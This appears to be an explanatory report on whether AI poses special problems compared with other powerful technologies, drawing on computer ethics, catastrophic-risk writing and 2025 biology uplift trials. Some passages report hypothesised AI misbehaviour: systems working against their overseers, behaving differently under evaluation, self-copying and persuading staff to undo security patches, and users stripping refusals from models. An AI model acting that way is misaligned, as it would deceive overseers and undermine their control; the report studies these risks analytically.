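# Is AI a special problem, or one more powerful technology?

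## What would make a problem specific to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks that people otherwise do by perceiving, reasoning or using language, and the term also covers the machines themselves. Governments, companies and researchers worry about these machines for many reasons, some of them much older than AI. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much of the worry is specific to AI and how much applies to powerful technology in general.

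Here is one worry, stated twice. A handful of people with an AI system could do serious harm to thousands of strangers. A handful of people with a stolen canister of nerve agent could do serious harm to thousands of strangers. Both sentences make sense, and the obvious precautions are similar: restrict access, watch for thieves, punish the culprits. Now try a different worry, that the AI system may be working towards a goal nobody gave it. Put the canister into that sentence and it falls apart, because canisters have no goals. (An employee fits it rather well, which complicates things.)

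In this report, *technology* means any tool, material or method that people make to do something that would be harder or impossible without it. *Technological leverage* is how much one person or group can affect the world with a given tool and a given amount of effort. A nerve agent gives far more of it than a kitchen knife. A *learning system* gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards, whereas a programmer writes out the behaviour of ordinary software. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) applies the word to anything that creates change, including chemical catalysts, but that definition is too broad to distinguish AI from other technologies.

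### The same argument, about computers

People had this argument about computers before they had it about AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, it began in the 1970s between Walter Maner and Deborah Johnson, two colleagues at Old Dominion University. While teaching medical ethics, Maner noticed that cases often became more complicated when computers were involved, and he thought some of the resulting problems were wholly new. Johnson agreed that computers gave old problems a new twist, but she did not believe they had created any wholly new ones.

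The philosopher James Moor supplied much of the vocabulary in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), where he argued that computers give people new choices for which they have no rules, or only inadequate ones. He called this gap a policy vacuum. Confusion about concepts often underlies it. For example, before anyone could say who owned a program, people had to decide whether it was more like a text (which copyright protects), a process (which a patent protects) or an idea (which belongs to nobody). Moor left out of computer ethics any wrong that involves computers only by accident. If a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, the law of theft covers the case.

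Moor thought computers were special because of their *logical malleability*: people can shape a computer to do anything that they can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. Because computers are so general, people end up using them everywhere, and policy vacuums appear wherever they do. Moor didn't think novelty made computers special, or low price, since pencils are cheap and abundant too.

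Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, gave three conditions for an ethical issue to count as unique to computing. The issue must be "characterized by the primary and essential involvement of computer technology", it must "exploit some unique property of that technology", and it must be one that "would not have arisen without the essential involvement of computing technology". He relaxed the last condition for some of his examples, claiming only that the issue would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form.

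To show that the computer was essential, Maner looked for analogies and argued that they failed. A satisfactory analogy had to involve a machine other than a computer and allow "the ready transfer of moral intuitions" from the familiar case to the new one. His first example was a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., which broke down on September 19, 1989. The system counted the days since January 1, 1900 and stored the count in a 16-bit word, which could hold no number above 32,767. That day the count reached 32,768. Maner rejected a car's odometer as an analogy. An odometer also rolls over to zero when it runs out of digits, but the car's engine and brakes keep working, whereas in the hospital one corrupted number stopped the whole system.

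This case is unique to AI only in a fairly weak sense. The system failed in a new way, but the moral problem (a hospital relied on equipment whose makers had not thought far enough ahead) could also arise with a boiler.

Maner gave a better case in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a later revision of his paper. He imagined a bank programmer who moves half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. The programmer makes $6,000 a year, and no customer loses anything worth noticing. Maner thought this came close to a new kind of stealing, in which the thief takes nothing of value. Moor had discussed a similar programmer, who pocketed the remainders when the bank rounded off interest. He called this ordinary stealing, but it interested him because someone had to work out how a bank could detect and prevent it.

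Herman Tavani, a philosopher who took up the dispute in the early 2000s, thought that people in it were confusing two claims. According to the summary of Tavani's textbook in McKinlay's *Introduction to Cyberethics* (2017), one claim is that the technology has unique features, the other is that the ethical issues are unique, and it is a fallacy to infer the second from the first. Maner made that inference in the abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, which states that some of the issues are unique because they "inherit" the unique properties of the technology. That inheritance needs an argument. Online bullying is easier and more anonymous than bullying on a playground, but it is still bullying. *Foundational issues in information ethics* sets out a much more demanding reading of uniqueness, on which some acts with computers would have to possess ethical qualities that no other type of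 act possesses. The half-cent thief falls far short of that standard, because what he does is wrong for the same reasons theft usually is.

*Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (Johnson, 2001) proposed a compromise that still holds up: computers produce new species of traditional moral issues. Each involves a familiar concern, such as property, privacy or harm, but has some feature that makes the familiar rules hard to apply. People had quarrelled over property for centuries, but never over a string of ones and zeros that anyone could copy without taking it from its owner. Johnson also rejected the idea that we can simply apply the old rules. How private an email ought to be depends on whether you think of it as a letter, a postcard or a phone call, and no existing rule determines which comparison is right.

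Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, reviewed the whole dispute and found none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique. They had not expected to find one, since moral issues in medicine and business also extend beyond their own fields. They noted that defenders of uniqueness could describe a problem more and more specifically until nothing else matched it, but they considered this defence safe and uninteresting. For example, no hospital before 1989 had run into trouble over day 32,768, but we learn little from knowing that.

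### The comparison test

Moor and Maner can both be right about the half-cent thief if we ask two questions instead of their one: whether the problem is new, and whether the old remedies work. The problem is theft, which isn't new, but not all of the old remedies work. A bank that relies on customers to report missing money will never catch this thief, because nobody misses half a cent, so it has to audit the program.

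Keeping those two questions apart gives a procedure for AI, which we can call the comparison test. We first state the worry plainly: who does what to whom, and by what means. Then we replace the AI system with something else. If the worry still makes sense, we look at what people already do about the substitute and ask whether it would work on AI. A problem is *AI-specific* if no substitute reproduces it, or if the known remedies fail on AI. The test also closes the loophole that Floridi and Sanders noticed, because we need to describe a problem only in enough detail to tell whether a remedy will work.

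Maner allowed only machines that are not computers as substitutes. This rule suited his purpose, but it is both too loose and too strict for choosing what to substitute for AI. Three comparison classes work better.

- **Other powerful technologies**, such as nerve agents, aircraft, nuclear reactors and engineered organisms. These show what follows from leverage alone.
- **Ordinary software**, the kind that programmers write line by line. Leave it out, and everything true of any computer program will look like a discovery about AI. Maner had already claimed for ordinary computers that their programs can defy inspection and that anyone can copy a file perfectly, and both claims now turn up in arguments about AI.
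- **Human or corporate delegates**, meaning the people and organisations to whom somebody hands a task: an employee, a contractor, a company. Brundage and Bryson point out that an organisation can count as an intelligent entity, since through its members it perceives its surroundings, processes what it finds and acts.

You need all three comparisons, because the choice of comparison can decide the answer in advance. Anything that responds to what people do looks unprecedented compared with bridges and bombs, but hardly anything about AI looks unprecedented compared with corporations.

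### New in kind, in degree or in combination

"New" covers several situations. A problem is new in kind if nothing of the sort could happen before. Johnson gives the example of releasing a computer virus, where one person alone in a room presses some keys and upsets the lives of thousands. Without computers, she writes, people could not even have understood the act. (She still puts it in a line with guns, aeroplanes and bombs, all of which changed what a person can do by moving a hand. The act is new in kind and the leverage is not.)

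A problem is new in degree if it was always possible and has become easier, cheaper or larger. A shop could always have kept a record of every sale to every customer, but shops mostly didn't because they would have had to pay too many clerks. That expense protected customers' privacy, although nobody had planned it and no law mentioned it. Computers made the records cheap to keep, and the protection disappeared. A change of degree can therefore remove a protection that people did not know they had. For this reason, Maner's later view that problems which computers merely aggravate deserve no special status seems too hasty.

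A problem could also be specific to AI because it combines familiar features that have never occurred together. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that future AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers, as computer worms do, and might also win people's trust and form coalitions with them. Worms and confidence tricksters are both old problems with known remedies. Security teams patch the hole a worm came through, and police warn a trickster's neighbours and make an arrest. A system with both abilities could persuade an employee to undo the patch, and the police would have nobody to arrest. The example shows how two remedies can fail together even if each works well enough against the threat it was meant for, though whether anyone will build such a system is a separate question.

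### A biased hiring model

Suppose a large employer trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to screen applicants. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, all about equally good at the job. The model passes 400 of the men and 240 of the women. These numbers are invented, but Bengio and colleagues list discrimination by algorithms among the harms that were already evident when they wrote.

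Women can lose jobs for reasons unconnected with the work whether a hiring model, a paper test, a hand-written rule or a recruiter screens them. A test that takes all its reading passages from military manuals favors men if more of them have served. A rule that deducts five points for any career gap longer than a year puts mothers at a disadvantage. A recruiter may simply prefer men. It is hard to think of a case where moral intuitions transfer more readily to AI. Scale doesn't set the model apart either, since a publisher can sell one bad test to a thousand employers.

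So the problem is old, and most of the remedies carry over. An auditor can compare pass rates, and 40 percent against 24 percent is a reason to look harder whether the scores came from a paper test or a model. The model is easier to check than a recruiter in one respect, because the auditor can repeatedly submit the same application with only the first name changed, which might make a recruiter suspicious. The employer can also show whether scores predict performance on the job, though this check has an old weakness. If managers rate women unfairly, the performance records are unfair too.

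Inspection is the remedy that is hard to apply to a trained model. A reviewer can read the paper test and replace the military manuals, and a programmer can find the line about career gaps and delete it, but a trained model has no such line. Even if the employer removes every mention of sex from the applications, the model may still infer it from the name of a women's college or a netball team. Fixing this means retraining the model and repeating the whole audit, because the new version may produce the same result in another way.

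Discrimination in hiring is therefore not specific to AI, though the problem of finding and fixing its cause inside the system may be. But a large enough set of hand-written rules can also become too complicated for people to understand, as Maner complained about ordinary programs. Such a set is a fairer comparison for a large model than a single rule about career gaps.

### Could people wrong an AI system?

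Everyone agrees who the victim is in the hiring case, but AI also raises the stranger question of whether the system itself could be a victim. Philosophers say that a thing has *moral status* if people owe it something for its own sake. A council that lets a bridge rust wrongs the people who drive over it but not the bridge itself, which has no moral status.

Whether people can wrong something they manufactured is an old question, though it looks entirely new if we compare AI with bridges. People design, make, own and sell laboratory mice engineered to grow tumours, and most of us would still say that whoever hurts such a mouse for no reason wrongs it. For at least one product, then, the usual answer is yes. Maner's rule that an analogy must involve a machine would have excluded the mouse, and therefore this answer, from the discussion.

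The implications for AI depend on what you think moral status is based on, but neither Johnson's position nor Floridi and Sanders's makes AI a special case. Johnson wrote that ethical issues are always about human beings. Taken literally, that excludes AI systems, but it also excludes mice, which is a good reason not to take it literally. Floridi and Sanders propose basing ethics on information objects rather than on life or pain. On their view, AI systems would presumably have some claim on us, but so would a great deal of ordinary software.

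Many people hold instead that what matters is whether a thing can feel, which is harder to judge in an AI model than in a mouse. People judge a mouse's pain by its nervous system, which is much like their own, and by the way it guards a wound. An AI model has neither nerves nor wounds. It can produce sentences about suffering, but a system that learned from human writing could be expected to do that whether or not it suffered. The protections for mice are also hard to apply to AI. A laboratory can reduce the number of mice it uses because it can count them. But if a company runs a million identical copies of a model and deletes all but one, it is not obvious whether it has done something terrible many times over or done no harm.

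If moral status depends on feeling, then the moral status of AI systems is an AI-specific problem on the comparison test, because the question of what can feel is old but the existing ways of answering it fail for AI systems. This holds even if no AI system feels anything. Brundage and Bryson mention human attachment to social robots and software as something that sets AI apart, but attachment is evidence about the people, just as children's love for teddy bears is not evidence that the bears can suffer.

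### The differences people claim for AI

Writers on AI policy have been listing AI's special features for about a decade. In 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Brundage and Bryson named three: AI extends automation into work that machines could not previously do, it acts with some independence and unpredictability, and people can grow attached to it. They also wrote that AI resembles electricity in being a *general-purpose technology*, one that can raise productivity in a great many industries, and that it resembles the rest of computing in depending on both hardware and software.

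Eight years later Bengio and 24 co-authors, including computer scientists, lawyers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gave a more alarming list. They urged governments to learn from other safety-critical technologies, but said advanced AI has far more potential than any of them to act and generate ideas on its own, improve explosively, actively work against people and cause irreversible damage. They also wrote that AI decisions are opaque, that systems develop abilities nobody programmed or foresaw, and that operators can make millions of copies of a system.

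These are candidates, and each has some nearest relative outside AI to compare it with.

| Claimed difference | Who claims it | Nearest thing outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does work that machines could not do before | Brundage and Bryson | Electricity; ordinary computers |
| Acts independently and unpredictably | Brundage and Bryson; Bengio and colleagues | An employee or contractor |
| Attracts human attachment | Brundage and Bryson | Pets, dolls |
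| Is opaque and has unforeseen abilities | Bengio and colleagues | Very large hand-written programs |
| Exists in millions of copies | Bengio and colleagues | Any software; computer worms |
| Works against the people in charge, or behaves differently under test | Bengio and colleagues | A dishonest employee |
| Speeds up its own improvement | Bengio and colleagues | Computers that engineers use to design computers |
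| Causes irreversible damage | Bengio and colleagues | Nuclear war; the extinction of a species |

Some of these parallels are closer than others. Engineers use computers to design new computers, but this is a distant parallel to self-improvement because the engineers still do most of the designing. The parallel for behaviour under test comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write that advanced systems might behave differently during an evaluation "like humans". As worded, their main claim is also one of degree. They write that advanced AI "far outstrips other technologies" in its potential for these things, which allows that other technologies have some of it. Part of their list was a forecast, since in May 2024 they described the AI systems of the day as having limited autonomy. What they wrote about undesirable goals and loss of control concerned systems that companies were still trying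 to build.

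## What problem do all powerful technologies share?

A worry about AI isn't new if it already applies to nerve agents or nuclear weapons, so it helps to know how much trouble powerful technologies can cause without AI. People have warned about powerful technologies in general since at least the 1950s.

### From von Neumann to Bostrom

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on nuclear weapons and early computers, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the world was running out of room. People had used faster machines to do bigger things in the same time, he wrote, rather than the same things in less time, because human habits and reaction times hardly change. The world could absorb the strain while states and industries still had somewhere to expand, but by 1955 a single technology, such as nuclear weapons, could affect the whole earth. He also expected people to control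 the climate within a few decades, perhaps by spreading coloured matter on the ice caps, and thought a country that did so could change the weather a quarter of the way around the globe.

Von Neumann didn't blame any particular invention. The dangerous techniques are the useful ones or their close relatives, and he thought nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs". For this reason he expected bans to fail. A country that broke a ban would gain an advantage over those that kept it, and an authority strong enough to stop cheating everywhere could exist only if the world had already settled its political quarrels. He recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence, which is good advice but hard to write into a law. (He also thought energy might be free within a few decades, which supports his own remark that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong.)

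In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that older ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, since nobody could do much to people living centuries later. Modern technology has effects that accumulate, often can't be reversed, and fall on people who are not yet born and so cannot object. Jonas proposed that we act only in ways compatible with the continued existence of genuine human life, and that we give gloomy forecasts more weight than cheerful ones when the stakes are high. This rule is hard to apply when every option has a gloomy forecast. For example, a government deciding whether to build nuclear reactors risks a meltdown if it builds them and more warming if it burns coal instead.

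Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried that very few people might be needed to cause a catastrophe. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he noted that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might one day require little more than knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after its maker was dead. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous research, the policy that von Neumann had called hopeless 45 years earlier.

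The philosopher Nick Bostrom made these worries more definite in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and people can't put any of them back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one by luck. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but nobody had arranged for that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose instead that anyone could build a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could close every physics department and try to confiscate all the glass, but the expelled students would try to guess why, and some glass would remain.

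Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from doing harm, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. On this account, whether a technology would devastate civilisation depends partly on how people govern the world when it arrives.

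### More people with access

The danger can grow even if nobody becomes more wicked. Let N be the number of people or groups able to cause a catastrophe, and p the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that a particular one doesn't is 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 100,000:

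| Actors with access | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

If 100,000 actors each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they will cause one a year on average. A catastrophe in any given year isn't certain, because some years will have two or three and others none. Risk accumulates over years as it does across actors, so a thousand of these actors, who together pose a 1 percent risk each year, pose a risk of about 63 percent over a century.

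The value of p depends on whether someone wants to cause a catastrophe, knows how, can get the materials and escapes the police. *ASI existential risk* (Michael Nielsen, 2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence, describes how Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse, gathered more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen quotes. The cult's attacks killed dozens. We can't infer from one cult how common such groups are, but the case shows that wanting a catastrophe and having the chemicals may not be enough. Better technology could supply some of the missing competence.

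The formula assumes that actors are independent, but attackers imitate each other, and Bostrom expects more people to think of destroying a city once somebody has done it. Attackers also face the same defences, since one vaccine protects against every group that releases the same virus. Suppose a shared defence works perfectly in half of all years and in the other half p is one in 50,000. The average p is still one in 100,000, but 100,000 actors now give a 43 percent chance of a catastrophe in a year instead of 63 percent. However, the bad years bring two catastrophes on average, and a country that could recover from one might not recover from two. The formula also gives everybody the same p, although a laboratory that screens its staff is presumably safer than one that doesn't.

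Defence lowers p, the chance that any one actor succeeds. If vaccines, screening and police together stop nine attempts in ten, the risk from 100,000 actors falls from 63 percent to just under 10 percent. They would have to stop 99 in every 100 to bring the risk back to 1 percent, the level posed by a thousand actors.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. The reduction might be this small because, with a million actors, halving p still leaves the yearly chance in the table above 99 percent. Halving p helps a lot only if the technology is moderately dangerous, and nobody knows in advance how dangerous the next one will be.

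He therefore thinks that a general solution would need extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 a person per year it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that he says little about the drawbacks. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that black balls may exist but rejects state surveillance as the answer. One obvious reason to hesitate is that the officials who watch the cameras would hold enormous power and would have a p of their own.

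### Well-meaning people who misjudge

A group of altruists can have a similar problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one of several agents can take a step that affects them all. It shows that if each agent acts on its own judgement of the common good, the step will be taken more often than is best.

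Suppose ten laboratories have each found a way to make a flu virus more contagious. Publishing it would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 90 percent chance of realising this. With one laboratory, the risk of publication would be 10 percent, but with ten it is 65 percent, because one mistake is enough. The laboratory that publishes will be the one that most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. The EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, gives the example of the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Even if most Australians had chosen not to introduce them, others still could have.

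Background checks won't catch these people, because they mean well. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone. If the ten laboratories vote and publish only with a majority, at least six must be wrong for them to publish by mistake, which has a chance of about one in 7,000. But this figure again assumes that the laboratories judge independently, and the vote hardly helps if they have all read the same mistaken paper.

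According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, the three philosophers conceded that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a serious objection, since whistleblowers and unpopular scientists often had to act without anyone's consent. The objection is weaker where a mistake would be irreversible, because a society can tolerate many foolish experiments if it survives them all. The principle seems to me better suited to decisions about publishing the recipe for a virus than to decisions about publishing an unpopular theory.

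### Competition that rewards speed

People can also cause a disaster that everyone involved foresees and wants to avoid. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and they might well have gone ahead.

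Companies face a milder version of this problem. Two aircraft makers would both prefer to spend another year on testing, but if only one does, it loses its orders to the other. A regulator can solve this by requiring both to test. Countries usually have no such regulator, and von Neumann's point about bans makes the problem worse, because the more faithfully other countries obey a ban, the more a country gains by cheating.

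Competition can be dangerous even without powerful rivals. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. Making people twice as public-spirited would help only if the saving fell in a narrow range, say between 1 and 2 percent. Here a law that binds everyone is more promising than moral improvement, if enough countries can agree to pass it.

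### Steering before anyone knows where to go

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that arises even when nobody is malicious or in a hurry. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they can't yet tell what needs changing. By the time they can, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Some doctors objected within a few years, but they could not prove that small amounts of lead in the air would hurt anyone. By the time the proof came, refineries and millions of cars depended on lead, and drivers somewhere in the world could still buy leaded petrol for their cars until 2021. The early difficulty was mostly that suspicion of harm wasn't enough to stop a profitable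 product.

Sometimes even the experts don't foresee the danger. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted that their new hydrogen bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, because they assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Collingridge's advice was to favour technologies that people can easily correct or abandon after they find a fault. A city can follow this advice by using more than one type of power station. A technology is also easier to correct or abandon if it spreads slowly. But the advice is of little use for Joy's self-copying organisms or a published recipe, because neither can be withdrawn after release.

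### Would an obedient AI be safe?

Much AI safety research aims at *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Nielsen, a scientist who has written a book about neural networks, thinks the general problem means that alignment could succeed completely and still leave the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in place. An ASI would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

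Nielsen's argument begins with physics. Quantum mechanics helped to give us semiconductors, new materials and much of modern medicine, but it also helped to give us nuclear weapons. Nobody could have kept the understanding that led to the benefits and discarded the understanding that led to the weapons. Deep knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. A system that discovers a great many useful truths will therefore discover dangerous ones too. These may include what Nielsen calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. An aligned system does what its user intends, and some users intend mass harm, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

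Developers can train a system to refuse such users. Nielsen replies that armies and other developers will set different limits, and that anyone with a copy of a model can remove its refusals. He adds that alignment helps sell AI products. Training on human ratings made early chatbots polite enough to become popular, and their success helped start a race towards more powerful systems. He says many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

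I think Nielsen is right that control and safety are different things. A canister of nerve agent that works exactly as its owner intends is still dangerous to everyone else. But dual-use knowledge creates widespread danger only if it is also easy to act on, with no physical bottleneck in the way. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nielsen mentions that at least two people worked out plausible homemade designs, and suggests that nobody built them because fissile material is so hard to get.

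Nielsen also understates what alignment can do. A system that reliably refuses to help a cult lowers p for everyone who has no other system to turn to. Alignment also matters because a system that pursues its own goals would add to the danger from its users. Nielsen accepts that such a system could be dangerous, and objects only to treating it as the central problem.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) agrees with the critic who says this worry is about scientific ingenuity in general rather than ASI. He writes that without ASI on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem to future generations. AI matters to this part of his argument mainly because it would bring the problem on sooner.

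### Does defence keep up?

Nielsen's favourite objection to his own argument is that people have always allowed new inventions and dealt with the trouble afterwards. They responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol and to nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty, and future defenders will have AI too. If you had told someone in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have predicted ruin, and they would not have foreseen the rule of law, democracy and much else that made that power bearable.

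The formula makes this objection precise. If ten times as many people gain access but defence makes each of them ten times less likely to succeed, the risk stays about the same. Defenders also have advantages, since governments have far more money than cults and one successful vaccine can protect billions of people. We therefore can't conclude from the number of actors alone that catastrophe is coming.

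Nielsen answers that institutions may not have time to adapt, and that no law of nature makes defence as cheap as attack. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". The bomb was not preceded by a series of gradually larger ones that could have changed his mind.

Which side is right depends on the technology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. In the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and more than a million people had died by then. AI might shorten the design of the next vaccine to days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. The only defence against a nuclear explosion in the middle of a city is to prevent it.

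The ozone treaty also offers limited reassurance about self-copying weapons. A factory that secretly breaks the ozone treaty does a little damage, and inspectors have years to find it, whereas a treaty against self-copying weapons could fail completely the first time someone broke it.

### Building the defences first

If the result depends on whether defences arrive in time, one remedy is to change the order in which technologies are developed. Bostrom named this *differential technological development* in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thinks this makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because a vaccine that exists before the virus is much more useful than one that comes a year later. For example, he would fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks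 and discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make electricity slightly cheaper but also make nuclear bombs easier to build.

A forum post about von Neumann's essay, *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, remarks that he seems to think this approach is doomed. He thought any separation of useful from harmful research would break down within about a decade. But he wanted a permanent separation, and he allowed that in military secrecy even a few years' gain could be important. Bostrom's remedy often needs only a few years. Nielsen (2024) makes a related point in favour of imperfect bans in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, comparing them to the lock on his front door, which he uses even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

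The harder problem is telling which technologies are protective. Some cases are easy, such as flame-retardant building materials. But a missile shield might tempt a country to strike first, even though it looks purely defensive, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom warned against kinds of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) that any individual could use, while other people see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Nielsen found that well-informed people often say the answer is obvious, then give opposite answers. He recommends that independent evaluators keep reconsidering each case.

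Bostrom's 2002 paper best illustrates how hard it is to choose which technologies to promote. He listed superintelligence among those especially worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it on that list, though he has come to think that using it for defence might prove essential. Bostrom also acknowledges that if attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances, developing technologies in the right order will only delay the danger.

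## Which worries about AI are cases of that shared problem?

Several of the best-known worries about AI require only a malicious or hurried person with a better tool. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, examine three ways in which AI might lead to human extinction or a disaster of similar size. They call the control problem novel to AI. This is the danger that people will build a system they cannot control and whose goals conflict with theirs, and it did not exist before anyone built intelligent systems. Arms races and the use of AI as a weapon have more in common with nuclear weapons, so Vold and Harris give them less space. (One later sentence puts races on the novel side, so the sorting isn't perfectly firm.)

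This is only half of the comparison test, because an old problem may still need a new remedy. Vold and Harris conclude that autonomous weapons pose kinds of risk similar to those of nuclear weapons. But inspectors enforce nuclear treaties largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, which armed drones don't contain.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can magnify existing dangers. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's term *risk factor* for something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being the catastrophe itself. For example, a war between great powers might not end civilisation, but it could push the countries involved into building weapons that would. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI can already act as a risk factor by shifting power and weakening information security.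 They mostly set aside how AI might reduce the same dangers, so we can't tell from their argument whether AI makes the total risk larger or smaller.

None of this requires an AI system with aims of its own, or even a very general one. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a hostile expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is good only at biology.

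### Biological weapons

A chatbot that helps someone make a virus is most like a knowledgeable colleague. Such a colleague would have helped Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo and infected nobody, partly because they had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

By early 2025, some AI models were doing very well on tests of expert knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result doesn't show that a beginner could grow anything in a lab with o3's help.

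*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

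The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

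The trial is better evidence against AI having a very large effect than against it having a modest one. The researchers had planned for about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the others to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. However, the participants had an easier job than a terrorist would, since they didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

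AI helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 novices and found that those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. This comparison favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs. The models often did better on their own than novices did using them.

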